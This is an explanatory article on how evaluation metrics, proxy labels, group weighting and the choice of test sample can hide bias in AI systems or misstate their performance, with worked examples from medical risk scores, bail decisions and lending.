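# Choosing AI Evaluation Metrics That Do Not Hide Bias or Misrepresent the Deployed Population

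## What goes into an evaluation score

Evaluators score an AI system by running it on a set of cases, comparing its outputs with a record of the right answers, and summarizing the comparison in a number. Developers use these scores to choose between models, and customers use them to choose between products. Legislators have begun to rely on them too. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, expect standard tests to play a large part in showing that high-risk systems meet the EU AI Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

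It is easy to read a score as a property of the system, as weight is a property of a parcel. An exam mark is a better comparison: it depends on the candidate, but also on the questions and the marking scheme, and another examiner might have set both differently. For an AI system, six choices go into the mark:

1. the outcome of interest, meaning what the evaluator wants to know about;
2. the label, which is the recorded answer that marks each output right or wrong;
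3. the formula that turns outputs and labels into a number;
4. the averaging of results over groups of people or cases;
5. the sample of cases in the test;
6. the threshold or target that an organisation applies when the system is in use.

Changing any of these choices can change the score even when the system stays the same. The right choices depend on what the evaluation is for, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), makes defining the purpose the first step. In its example of a hiring tool, an employer who fears missing strong candidates needs a different formula from one who wants to filter out unqualified ones.

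### Metrics, benchmarks and KPIs

A metric is a formula that turns a system's outputs on a set of cases into a number. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed metric, so that different teams can compare systems on the same basis. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark as an evaluation that has become standardised. A key performance indicator, or KPI, is a number an organisation tracks to judge whether a system in use is doing its job. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a key performance indicator as "a metric of progress toward intended results".

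The terms "evaluation" and "metric" don't have settled meanings. The International Network calls any set of tasks for a model an "evaluation", and notes that others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing exercise. In management, a "metric" often includes a target. *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) reserves the word for measures and assessment results that track progress against a set target, which is much closer to a KPI than to a formula like accuracy. An engineer and a compliance officer can therefore agree on "the metric" and mean different things.

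A benchmark uses a fixed set of cases, while a KPI is calculated from whatever cases arrive. A KPI can therefore rise or fall because the people using the service have changed, even if the system has not. Many KPIs also don't use labels. For example, the number of applications a tool processes in an hour is a good KPI for some purposes, but it doesn't measure how many of the decisions were correct.

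### From a concept to a recorded answer

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) applies to AI a four-level scheme that social scientists use to measure things nobody can observe directly. The top level is a background concept, the loose cluster of meanings that people attach to a word such as "helpful" or "toxic". The second is a systematised concept, usually an explicit definition. The third is the measurement instruments, such as guidelines for human annotators or scoring rules, and the fourth is the measurements themselves.

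The outcome of interest belongs to the upper two levels and the label to the lower two, and an evaluation can go wrong at any step from one level to the next. Two teams may disagree about what "toxic" should mean, or they may agree on a definition but find that their instructions to annotators do not capture it. The scheme separates these problems because better annotation cannot fix a poor definition. Construct validity is the usual name for the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure.

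The International Network warns that evaluators who decide to automate grading come under pressure to measure whatever a machine can score easily, and may favour a proxy over what they care about. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

### The confusion matrix

Many AI systems answer a yes-or-no question, and most of the common metrics for these systems are calculated from a table of four counts called the confusion matrix. For example, a medical model called ADNEX estimates, before surgery, the probability that a woman's ovarian tumour is malignant. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) analysed its results for 894 women, treating every woman with an estimate of 10% or more as high risk.

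| | Tumour malignant | Tumour benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (flagged) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Low risk (not flagged) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

"Positive" here means only that the condition is present or that the model flagged it. Five numbers follow from the table by division.

| Metric | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
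|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all women whose tumour is malignant | 434 / 894 | 48.5% |
| Sensitivity | Share of malignant tumours that the model flags | 414 / 434 | 95.4% |
| False positive rate | Share of benign tumours that the model wrongly flags | 164 / 460 | 35.7% |
| Precision | Share of flagged tumours that are malignant | 414 / 578 | 71.6% |
| Accuracy | Share of all women whom the model classifies correctly | 710 / 894 | 79.4% |

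Prevalence describes the women, and the other four describe the model's performance on them. People often confuse sensitivity and precision, which have the same numerator, the number of women with cancer whom the model flagged. Sensitivity divides that number by all the women who have cancer, whom nobody can identify at the time of prediction. Precision divides it by all the women the model flagged, so it is the figure that matters to a patient who has just received a high-risk result.

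Precision also depends heavily on who is in the sample. Almost half of these tumours were malignant. In a clinic where only one in ten tumours was malignant, a model with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would have a precision of about 23%.

The 10% cut-off is the threshold, the score above which an output counts as a positive decision. Setting it is a judgment about harm, because a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman who has cancer, as Van Calster and colleagues explain. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds ranging from 5% (nineteen unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). Raising the threshold generally lowers the number of both true positives and false positives. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a training page for developers,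 gives the example of a spam filter that, at a threshold of 0.95, seldom catches a legitimate email but lets through spam that it scored at 0.51. The 95.4% in the table is the sensitivity of ADNEX at a threshold of 10%, and a hospital that uses 40% should expect a lower sensitivity.

A target turns a KPI into a pass or fail, much as a threshold turns the score for a single case into a yes or no. Suppose a health authority requires that at least 70% of the women a model flags have cancer. ADNEX passes on the sample above, at 71.6%, but with the same error rates it would fail badly in the clinic where one tumour in ten is malignant.

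All of these metrics use the model's estimates only after the threshold has converted them to yes or no. Calibration is the agreement between the estimated probabilities themselves and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of women with an estimate of 20% have a malignant tumour. ADNEX's estimates were too low on this sample, which had 23% more malignant tumours than they implied. A woman with an estimate just under the 10% threshold therefore probably had a true risk above it. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities and kept the same threshold, sensitivity rose and precision fell.

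### One system, two populations

A second example illustrates the remaining choices, the averaging and the sample. A group can be any part of the population whose results an evaluator examines separately, such as an age band, a region, a make of scanner or a type of request. The test set in this example has 1,000 people, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The system is right for 95% of group A and 60% of group B. It therefore gets 855 plus 60, or 915, of the 1,000 answers right, and the evaluator reports an accuracy of 91.5%.

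Now an organisation deploys the system in a population that is half group A and half group B. Of every 1,000 people, the system is right for 475 from group A and 300 from group B, so its accuracy in use is 77.5%. That is 14 percentage points lower than before, although the system, the labels and the formula are unchanged.

Both figures come from one equation:

**overall score = sum over groups of (group share × group score)**

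The equation gives 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5% for the test set and 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5% for the place of use. This reveals two separate problems. The sum does not show the gap between 95% and 60%, and the shares in the test set differ from those in the place of use.

Very different group scores can add up to the same total. A system that was right for 91.5% of each group would get the same overall score as the one above, which has an error rate eight times as high for group B as for group A. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) makes this point about facial recognition in policing, where equal overall accuracy can conceal unequal error rates between demographic groups. The smaller the group, the less its errors lower the overall score. If accuracy for group B fell by half, from 60% to 30%, the overall score on the test set would drop by only three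 points, to 88.5%.

The shares distort the score when those in the test set differ from those in the deployed population, meaning the people, cases and conditions that the system meets in use. With two groups, the error is the change in group B's share multiplied by the gap between the group scores, which here is 0.4 × 35 points, or the missing fourteen. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives a version for any number of groups, in which the effect depends on how far the shares move, how much the groups' error rates differ, and whether the shares move towards the groups with more errors. If the system served both groups equally well, changing the shares would not affect the score. If group B's share were smaller in use than in the test set, the benchmark would make the system look slightly worse than it is.

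A test set with the wrong group shares can also reverse the ranking of two systems. A rival system that is right for 91% of each group would score below the first system's 91.5% on the test set, but it would be 13.5 points more accurate in the half-and-half population. The two systems tie when group B makes up 11.4% of cases, just above its 10% share of the test set. Above 11.4%, a buyer who follows the benchmark will choose the less accurate system.

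Correcting the group shares and reporting each group's score solve separate problems. With the correct shares, the average is 77.5%, which is right for that population but doesn't show that group B scores 60%. Publishing the two group scores reveals the gap, but readers still need a particular town's shares to estimate how many errors to expect there.

It helps to state in advance the target population that the evaluation's claim is meant to cover. Even careful statistics can leave that population unspecified. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and finds that two language models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. This distinction is useful, but "similar" means similar to the questions already in the benchmark. If people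 in group B ask about things the benchmark's writers never thought of, neither figure measures accuracy on those questions.

The calculation for the half-and-half population also assumed that the cases within each group, and their labels, follow the same pattern in the test and in use, and that only the groups' shares differ. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. The assumption can fail in real deployments. If group B's photographs in the new place come from older cameras, its accuracy might be 50% instead of 60%, and the overall figure would be 72.5%. Neither correcting the shares nor reweighting, which counts some test cases more than others to match the target population, can reveal this. If the test set has nobody from group B, there is no group score to put into the equation.

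The equation holds for metrics that average a value computed for each case, such as accuracy. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) calls these metrics decomposable. The equation also holds for sensitivity, provided each group's share is its share of the cases in which the condition is actually present, not its share of all cases. It fails for AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case is scored above a randomly chosen negative one, because some of those pairs combine cases from different groups and so belong to neither group's score.

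## When the outcome being scored is a biased stand-in

A correctly calculated metric can still be biased if the labels are wrong more often for some groups than for others. The risk is greatest when the label is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as medical cost used to measure medical need or arrests used to measure crime.

Call the outcome of interest Y and the recorded label Y*. The error rate of the label in group g is

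**e(g) = P(Y\* ≠ Y, given group g)**

The evaluator wants to know how often the system's output matches the true outcome, Y, but can only count how often it matches the recorded outcome, Y*. If the record's error rate, e(g), is higher for one group, a system scores better by making the same errors as the record.

Suppose a clinic serves two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group have a disease. The clinic's records list all 200 in group A but only 120 in group B, because the other 80 never got a diagnosis. Model T flags everyone who has the disease, while Model R flags everyone the records list as having it.

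| | Accuracy against the records, group A | Accuracy against the records, group B | True accuracy, group A | True accuracy, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model T | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Model R | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

An evaluator who relies on the records will choose Model R, which misses 80 of the 200 ill people in group B. Reporting each group separately doesn't help, because Model T still appears to work worse for group B and Model R appears perfectly fair.

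Fairness rules that use the same labels have the same weakness. In a simulation of lending with biased labels, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that only the rule equalising the share of favourable decisions removed the differences between groups. That rule needs no labels, and its success was an artefact of how the simulation generated the bias.

Label errors that are equally common in every group do less harm. In the earlier example, the system is right for 95% of group A and 60% of group B. If one label in ten is wrong in each group, independently of the system's errors, measured accuracy is 0.9 × true accuracy + 0.1 × (1 − true accuracy), which gives 86% for group A and 58% for group B. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 28, but group A still scores higher. Such label errors also wouldn't change which of two competing systems scores higher.

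### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial risk scores to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the largest of these tools. Unusually for outside researchers, they could see the tool's inputs, its scores, the outcome its makers had trained it to predict, and the patients' later health records.

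The data came from a large academic hospital, covered 2013 to 2015, and included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 whom the researchers classed as White. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary-care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The tool used one year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year. Cost looked like a reasonable target, since sicker patients generally cost more, insurance claims already contain the figures, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The industry also judged these tools by how well they predicted cost, which was the Society of Actuaries' measure of accuracy when it compared the ten most widely used ones.

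The tool was well calibrated for cost in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the tool was not well calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

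Both results are possible because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, competing demands from work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the causes, a tool that predicts cost accurately will, on average, give a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient.

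To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a corrected list by repeatedly swapping a White patient above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real tool could be expected to reach 46.5%, because the swaps used the conditions that patients turned out to have. To get a better idea of what is achievable, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their training label, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each.

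| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

An evaluator who compares these models on cost will choose the one trained on total cost, because it scores about four points higher than the one trained on chronic conditions. That choice nearly halves the Black share of the high-risk group.

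Doctors helped decide who enrolled, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same pattern: Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost. With the same inputs and training process, this cut the excess to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction. The result came from the manufacturer's data, and the researchers still had to get the change into a future version of the product.

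New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose Optum business makes the tool, to stop using it or show there was no problem, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). In a letter quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, the regulators called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not". Optum said it appreciated the research but considered the conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

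The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for illness. A condition enters the record only after a diagnosis, so if Black patients have less access to doctors, the count probably understates their illness and the true gap is larger. Hospitals also use need as a proxy for benefit. They want to enrol the patients who will benefit most, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs.

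### Outcomes that exist only after an earlier decision

A court can learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing or be rearrested only if the judge releases that person on bail. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The people with recorded outcomes are not a random sample, because an earlier decision selected them.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a company that made small loans. When a human officer approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but loans that the officer refused and the system would have approved were never made, so they had no repayment record.

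Selection can distort a comparison between groups as well as an overall score. If judges detain Black defendants more readily than White defendants, the Black defendants who are released, and so have recorded outcomes, have met a stricter standard than the White ones. Comparing error rates among released defendants then means comparing groups that were selected by different standards.

New York City's courts assign cases to bail judges almost at random, and some judges release far more people than others. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) uses these differences to estimate the missing outcomes for detained defendants. Suppose judges who release 70% of Black defendants see misconduct in 20% of those they release, judges who release 80% see it in 22%, and judges who release 90% see it in 24%. Extending the line to a judge who releases everyone gives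 26%, which estimates the rate for all Black defendants, including those in detention. The same method estimates how often the algorithm recommends release for people who would commit misconduct if released. Together, these estimates give the algorithm's error rates for each group.

Arnold and colleagues examined a machine-learning model set to release 73% of defendants, the city's average release rate. It recommended release for White defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. A later paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), found that a conventional model trained only on released defendants gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than it gave White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Correcting the inputs and the missing outcomes removed this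 difference and reduced the model's mean squared error by 12.1%.

These estimates depend on the extrapolation, since no judge releases everyone. They also still rely on another proxy, because "misconduct" includes rearrest, which depends on where the police patrol as well as on what the defendant did.

Many organisations have no random assignment, but they can still calculate how uncertain their comparison of the officers and the AI system is. Suppose that 15% of all loan applicants are people whom the officers refused and the AI system would approve. If all of them would have defaulted, the AI system is wrong about each one and its error rate rises by 15 percentage points relative to the officers'; if all would have repaid, the officers are wrong and it falls by 15 points. The difference between the two error rates could therefore lie anywhere in a 30-point range, however many applicants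 there are.

Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), use a randomised trial to compare people who decide with AI recommendations and people who decide without them. D'Amour explains that this design can measure the difference between the two groups' error rates even though some outcomes are missing. In a lending trial, random assignment makes the share of applicants who would repay the same in both arms, on average, so if one arm approves fewer of these applicants, it must have refused more of them.

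### Untested patients recorded as healthy

In medicine, patients whose outcomes are missing often get the wrong label. For example, developers of models that predict sepsis or other infections commonly take their labels from laboratory results and count untested patients as negative. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) calls a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", and calls a group "undertested" if doctors test it less than another group at the same level of risk.

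Undertesting doesn't always lead to a gap in performance. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens show that a model will rank patients equally well in both groups if the groups have the same mix of characteristics and the same risk for any given characteristics, because nothing in the data would then let the model tell the groups apart. Undertesting also causes no missed diagnoses if the untested patients are all healthy. The danger arises when the groups differ, for example because heart attacks produce different symptoms in women and men.

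In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) measured testing differences in emergency visits at a hospital in Boston and another in Ann Arbor. They paired visits by Black and White patients of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency). This left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor. The Ann Arbor results were similar to the Boston results below.

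| Test | White patients tested | Black patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a marker of heart damage) | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Matching removed most of the gap in blood counts, which had been 9.1 points. Even a small remaining difference of less than one point matters more for a test that few patients get. If the missing blood cultures would have found infections as often as the ones that were done, the records would contain about 8% fewer infections for Black patients than for comparable White patients. The real shortfall is probably smaller, because doctors tend to test the sickest patients first. Nobody can calculate it from these records, because they contain no diagnosis for an infection that doctors never looked for. The troponin result is in the opposite direction, so the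 direction of the label error may differ between diseases.

Doctors' decisions can also affect a score through the model's inputs. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems. The model's AUROC was 0.62 over all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When evaluators left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Part of the higher score may therefore have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, though how much is uncertain because the shorter window also changes the mix of cases. In a similar check of an updated version, the AUROC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. A model that depends on doctors' suspicions will be least useful for patients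 in whom doctors are slow to suspect sepsis.

### Annotators that err more for one group

Sometimes the outcome is available for everyone, but the person or machine that labels it makes more errors for one group. In medical imaging, the label is often an outline drawn around a tumour or an organ. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators tend to draw outlines too tightly or too loosely when contrast is low, as it can be on some skin tones. Expert outlines are also expensive, so many datasets now include machine-drawn ones.

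Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, tested how machine labels affect an evaluation. They used breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients, each with one tumour outline from an expert and one from an automated tool. They measured quality by the Dice score, which is 0 when two outlines don't overlap and 1 when they are identical. The automated outlines were worse for younger women, scoring above 0.8 about 70% as often for women aged 40 or under as for women aged 55 or over.

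The researchers then trained a new model on equal numbers of women from three age groups and scored it against both sets of outlines. The gap between the best and worst age groups was 0.040 against the experts' outlines and 0.056 against the automated ones, which is 40% larger, so the biased labels made this model look less fair than it was. Training on the automated outlines did make a model less fair, though, with a gap of 0.066 against the experts' outlines.

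Machine labels can also make a gap look smaller. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) scored one model's outlines of the neck vertebrae and discs on 76 MRI scans against both expert and machine labels. The average Dice score was 0.897 with expert labels and 0.973 with machine labels. The gap between the best and worst age groups fell from 2.7 points to 0.6, on a scale of 100. Yet the number of statistically significant differences between groups rose from 0 to 11 out of 63 tests, and all 11 were for age.

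The machine labels came from a second model trained on some of the same expert labels as the model under test. The two models made similar errors, so agreement between them was high and varied little from patient to patient. The standard deviation within age groups fell by about three-quarters, so the statistical tests could detect a difference too small to matter to patients. An auditor who looked only at significance would have flagged the 0.6-point gap and missed the 2.7-point gap.

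Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem if the new labels have the same bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that even when label bias is relatively weak, it may be better to leave a disadvantaged group out of the training data than to include it.

### Checking a proxy against a second measure

All these cases raise the question of construct validity, or how well a label captures its concept. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites an argument by Jacobs and Wallach that many fairness failures come from a mismatch between a concept such as "risk" or "merit" and the proxy that represents it. An evaluator can look for such a mismatch by comparing the proxy with another measure of the same concept, group by group:

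1. Write down the concept, such as "need for medical care in the next year".
2. Choose a second measure whose errors have different causes from the proxy's.
3. Compare the groups' averages on the second measure among people with the same value of the proxy.
4. Compare the groups' averages on the proxy among people with the same value of the second measure.

Obermeyer and colleagues made both comparisons. Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost (the third step), and their care cost less than that of White patients with the same number of conditions (the fourth). The fourth step matters because the third can suggest bias where there is none. If a proxy is noisy but equally accurate for everyone, and one group is sicker on average, people in that group will tend to be sicker than others with the same proxy value. Noise can't explain the fourth result, because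 Black patients were sicker on average. Noise in the count of conditions would therefore have made their costs look higher than those of White patients with the same count, but their costs were lower.

When two measures disagree, at least one of them has errors that differ by group, but identifying which one requires outside knowledge. In the care-management study, independent evidence indicated that Black patients had less access to care, and laboratory results were consistent with the diagnoses.

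Agreement between two measures is reassuring only if they don't share errors. Juni and colleagues recommend being suspicious when a model's scores are much higher and much less variable against machine labels than against expert labels. Where no independent measure exists, experts can relabel a random sample from each group. About 400 cases per group are enough to estimate a label error rate of 10% to within three percentage points. The sample must include cases recorded as negative, because these include the missed diagnoses.

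If even that is too expensive, the 2026 study by Parikh and colleagues describes a screening method that needs no clean labels. It trains a model on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and counts the cases where the model's confident predictions differ from the labels. An evaluator can then compare the rate and direction of these differences between groups. The method only selects cases for expert review, because a difference may be the model's own error, and a model that has learned the annotators' bias may reproduce a wrong label.

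### When a proxy is good enough

Evaluators often use a proxy because they can't observe the true outcome. Police records omit unreported crimes, and hospital databases don't directly record how much care patients need. Refusing all proxies would make many systems impossible to evaluate, including some that may be better than the human decisions they would replace.

A proxy is acceptable when it is what the organisation wants to know. An insurer planning next year's budget needs to predict cost, and the care-management tool did that well for both groups. A proxy is also usable when it differs from the true outcome only by random noise. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that in this case, giving a model more information to predict the proxy generally improves its predictions of the true outcome too.

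That guarantee fails when the error is systematic. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on how much crime people commit, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences there lead to the same number of arrests. They are still more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood will therefore predict arrests better, but crime worse, than one that leaves it out. A developer who tests both models against arrest records will choose the one that uses neighbourhood.

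Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule is to leave out an input if, given the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. But only the correlation with the proxy can be measured from the data. When they studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county, they had to simulate true offending under a range of assumptions about neighbourhoods and crime, and whether to include neighbourhood as an input depended on those assumptions.

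The same approach works for a score when an evaluator can't observe the true outcome. The evaluator can report how the score would change with the assumed error in the label. Against the clinic's records, Model R has a sensitivity of 100% in group B. If the records miss a fifth of the ill people in that group, its true sensitivity is 80%, and if they miss two fifths, it is 60%. A clinic that would reject the model at 80% then knows how complete its records must be before it can rely on the score.

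## How the scoring formula weighs errors in different groups

A metric can favor one group over another even when every label is correct. It reduces several kinds of error to one number, so its formula has to give each error a weight. That weight often depends on how common the condition is in a group, or on how high the model's scores for that group tend to be.

### Precision where a condition is rare

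Suppose a system for detecting a disease has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (the share of healthy people it does not flag) in each of two groups. The disease affects 20% of group A and 2% of group B.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True positives | 180 | 18 |
| False positives | 80 | 98 |
| Precision | 69% | 16% |
| F1 score | 0.78 | 0.26 |
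| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, and equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flagged cases and positive cases. It is two-thirds lower in one group than in the other, although the system has the same error rates in both.

The precision figures are correct, but they don't show that the system is worse at detecting disease in group B. Requiring 69% precision in both groups would mean cutting the false positive rate in group B from 10% to 0.8% without losing sensitivity. Few systems could achieve that, so the developer would probably raise the threshold for group B and miss more of its ill members. This is one example of the wider conflict between fairness criteria.

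Accuracy is the same in both groups here only because sensitivity equals specificity. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, accuracy would be 88% in group A and 94% in group B. The system would look better for group B, where the disease is rare, because most people there are healthy and the system is good at recognising healthy people.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) classes accuracy as dependent on prevalence, and sensitivity, specificity and AUROC as independent of it. AUROC is independent of prevalence within a single group, as long as the distributions of scores among ill people and among healthy people stay the same, but not in a population that combines several groups.

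### AUROC and the pairs that cross groups

AUROC compares pairs made up of one positive and one negative case. If the population has two groups, there are four kinds of pair, because each member can come from either group. Kallus and Zhou gave the name xAUC to the values for pairs that cross groups in 2019. The overall figure is a weighted average of all four:

**overall AUROC = sum over all g and h of (group g's share of the positives × group h's share of the negatives × AUROC for positives from g against negatives from h)**

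If groups A and B each contain half of the positives and half of the negatives, each kind of pair has a weight of one quarter.

| | Negative from A | Negative from B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive from A | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Positive from B | 0.59 | 0.90 |

The overall AUROC is (0.90 + 0.99 + 0.59 + 0.90) / 4, or about 0.845. The system ranks an ill person from group B above a healthy person from group A only 59% of the time, which is little better than chance. Reporting AUROC separately for each group hides this problem, because both groups score 0.90 and the system appears to treat them equally.

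These numbers fit a pattern in which each group's scores follow bell curves of the same width, but everyone in group A scores about 1.5 standard deviations higher than a comparable person in group B. Prevalence is the same in both groups, so a higher average risk can't justify the higher scores. If a hospital uses one threshold for everybody that catches 90% of the ill people in group A, it will catch only 42% of those in group B. It will also wrongly flag 30% of the healthy people in group A and 2% in group B.

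In their work on undertesting, Chang and colleagues therefore measure both the gap between the within-group AUROCs, which is zero in this example, and the gap between the two cross-group values, which is 0.40.

Many evaluations measure only the first gap, or give it the most weight. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) uses the difference in AUROC between groups as its main fairness metric because it doesn't depend on a threshold. For the same reason, the metric misses the problem here, which appears when a hospital applies one threshold to both groups. The study also compares the share of people flagged in each group, which would reveal the problem.

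Cross-group pairs matter when an organisation uses the scores to rank people from different groups together. If two hospitals use the same model but each ranks only its own patients, nobody compares patients across hospitals, and the within-group figures are the right ones. If the hospitals share a waiting list, the model's ranking of cross-group pairs determines whether a patient from one hospital goes ahead of a patient from the other.

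### Which overall scores can be rebuilt from group scores

Statisticians call a measure collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its subgroup values. It is directly collapsible if the weights are the subgroups' shares of the population, according to *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026), which applies the idea to comparisons between medical treatments. The formulas for the common AI metrics show whether each one meets these definitions.

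| Metric | Weighted average of group values? | Weight of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Its share of all cases |
| Sensitivity | Yes | Its share of positive cases |
| Specificity | Yes | Its share of negative cases |
| Precision | Yes | Its share of flagged cases |
| F1 score | Yes | Its share of flagged cases plus positive cases |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of sensitivity and specificity) | Not in general | Sensitivity and specificity need different weights |
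| AUROC | No | Also needs the cross-group values |

Only accuracy is directly collapsible. To predict precision in a new population, an evaluator needs to know each group's share of the population and how many of its members the system will flag. Precision within a group will also change if the disease is more or less common there.

AUROC fails the test in the example above, because no weighted average of 0.90 and 0.90 can equal 0.845. The overall figure can also be higher than every group's figure. If the four values in the table stay the same but group A has 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, 81% of all pairs match a positive from A with a negative from B. The system almost always ranks these pairs correctly, so the overall AUROC rises to 0.97. It rises because the system gives higher scores to the group in which most people are ill, even though the system is no better at telling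 ill people from healthy people within either group.

The cross-group pairs can reverse a comparison between two systems. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that ranks everyone perfectly within each of three groups but orders people from different groups almost entirely by group. Its AUROC is 1.00 in each group alone, 0.75 in an equal mix of any two groups, and 0.67 in an equal mix of all three. A rival score has an AUROC of 0.71 in every group and every mix. The first score therefore has the higher AUROC in each group and in every possible mix of two groups, but the lower AUROC in the full population.

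Movahhedrad and colleagues tested whether reversals occur in practice by comparing 35 methods of estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong. They used 11,019 answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four sets, covering general knowledge, reading, mathematics and trivia. In the half of the data they kept for confirmation, one method beat the other on all four question sets in 239 of the 595 possible pairs of methods. In 66 of those 239 pairs, the losing method would win overall on some mix of the four sets.

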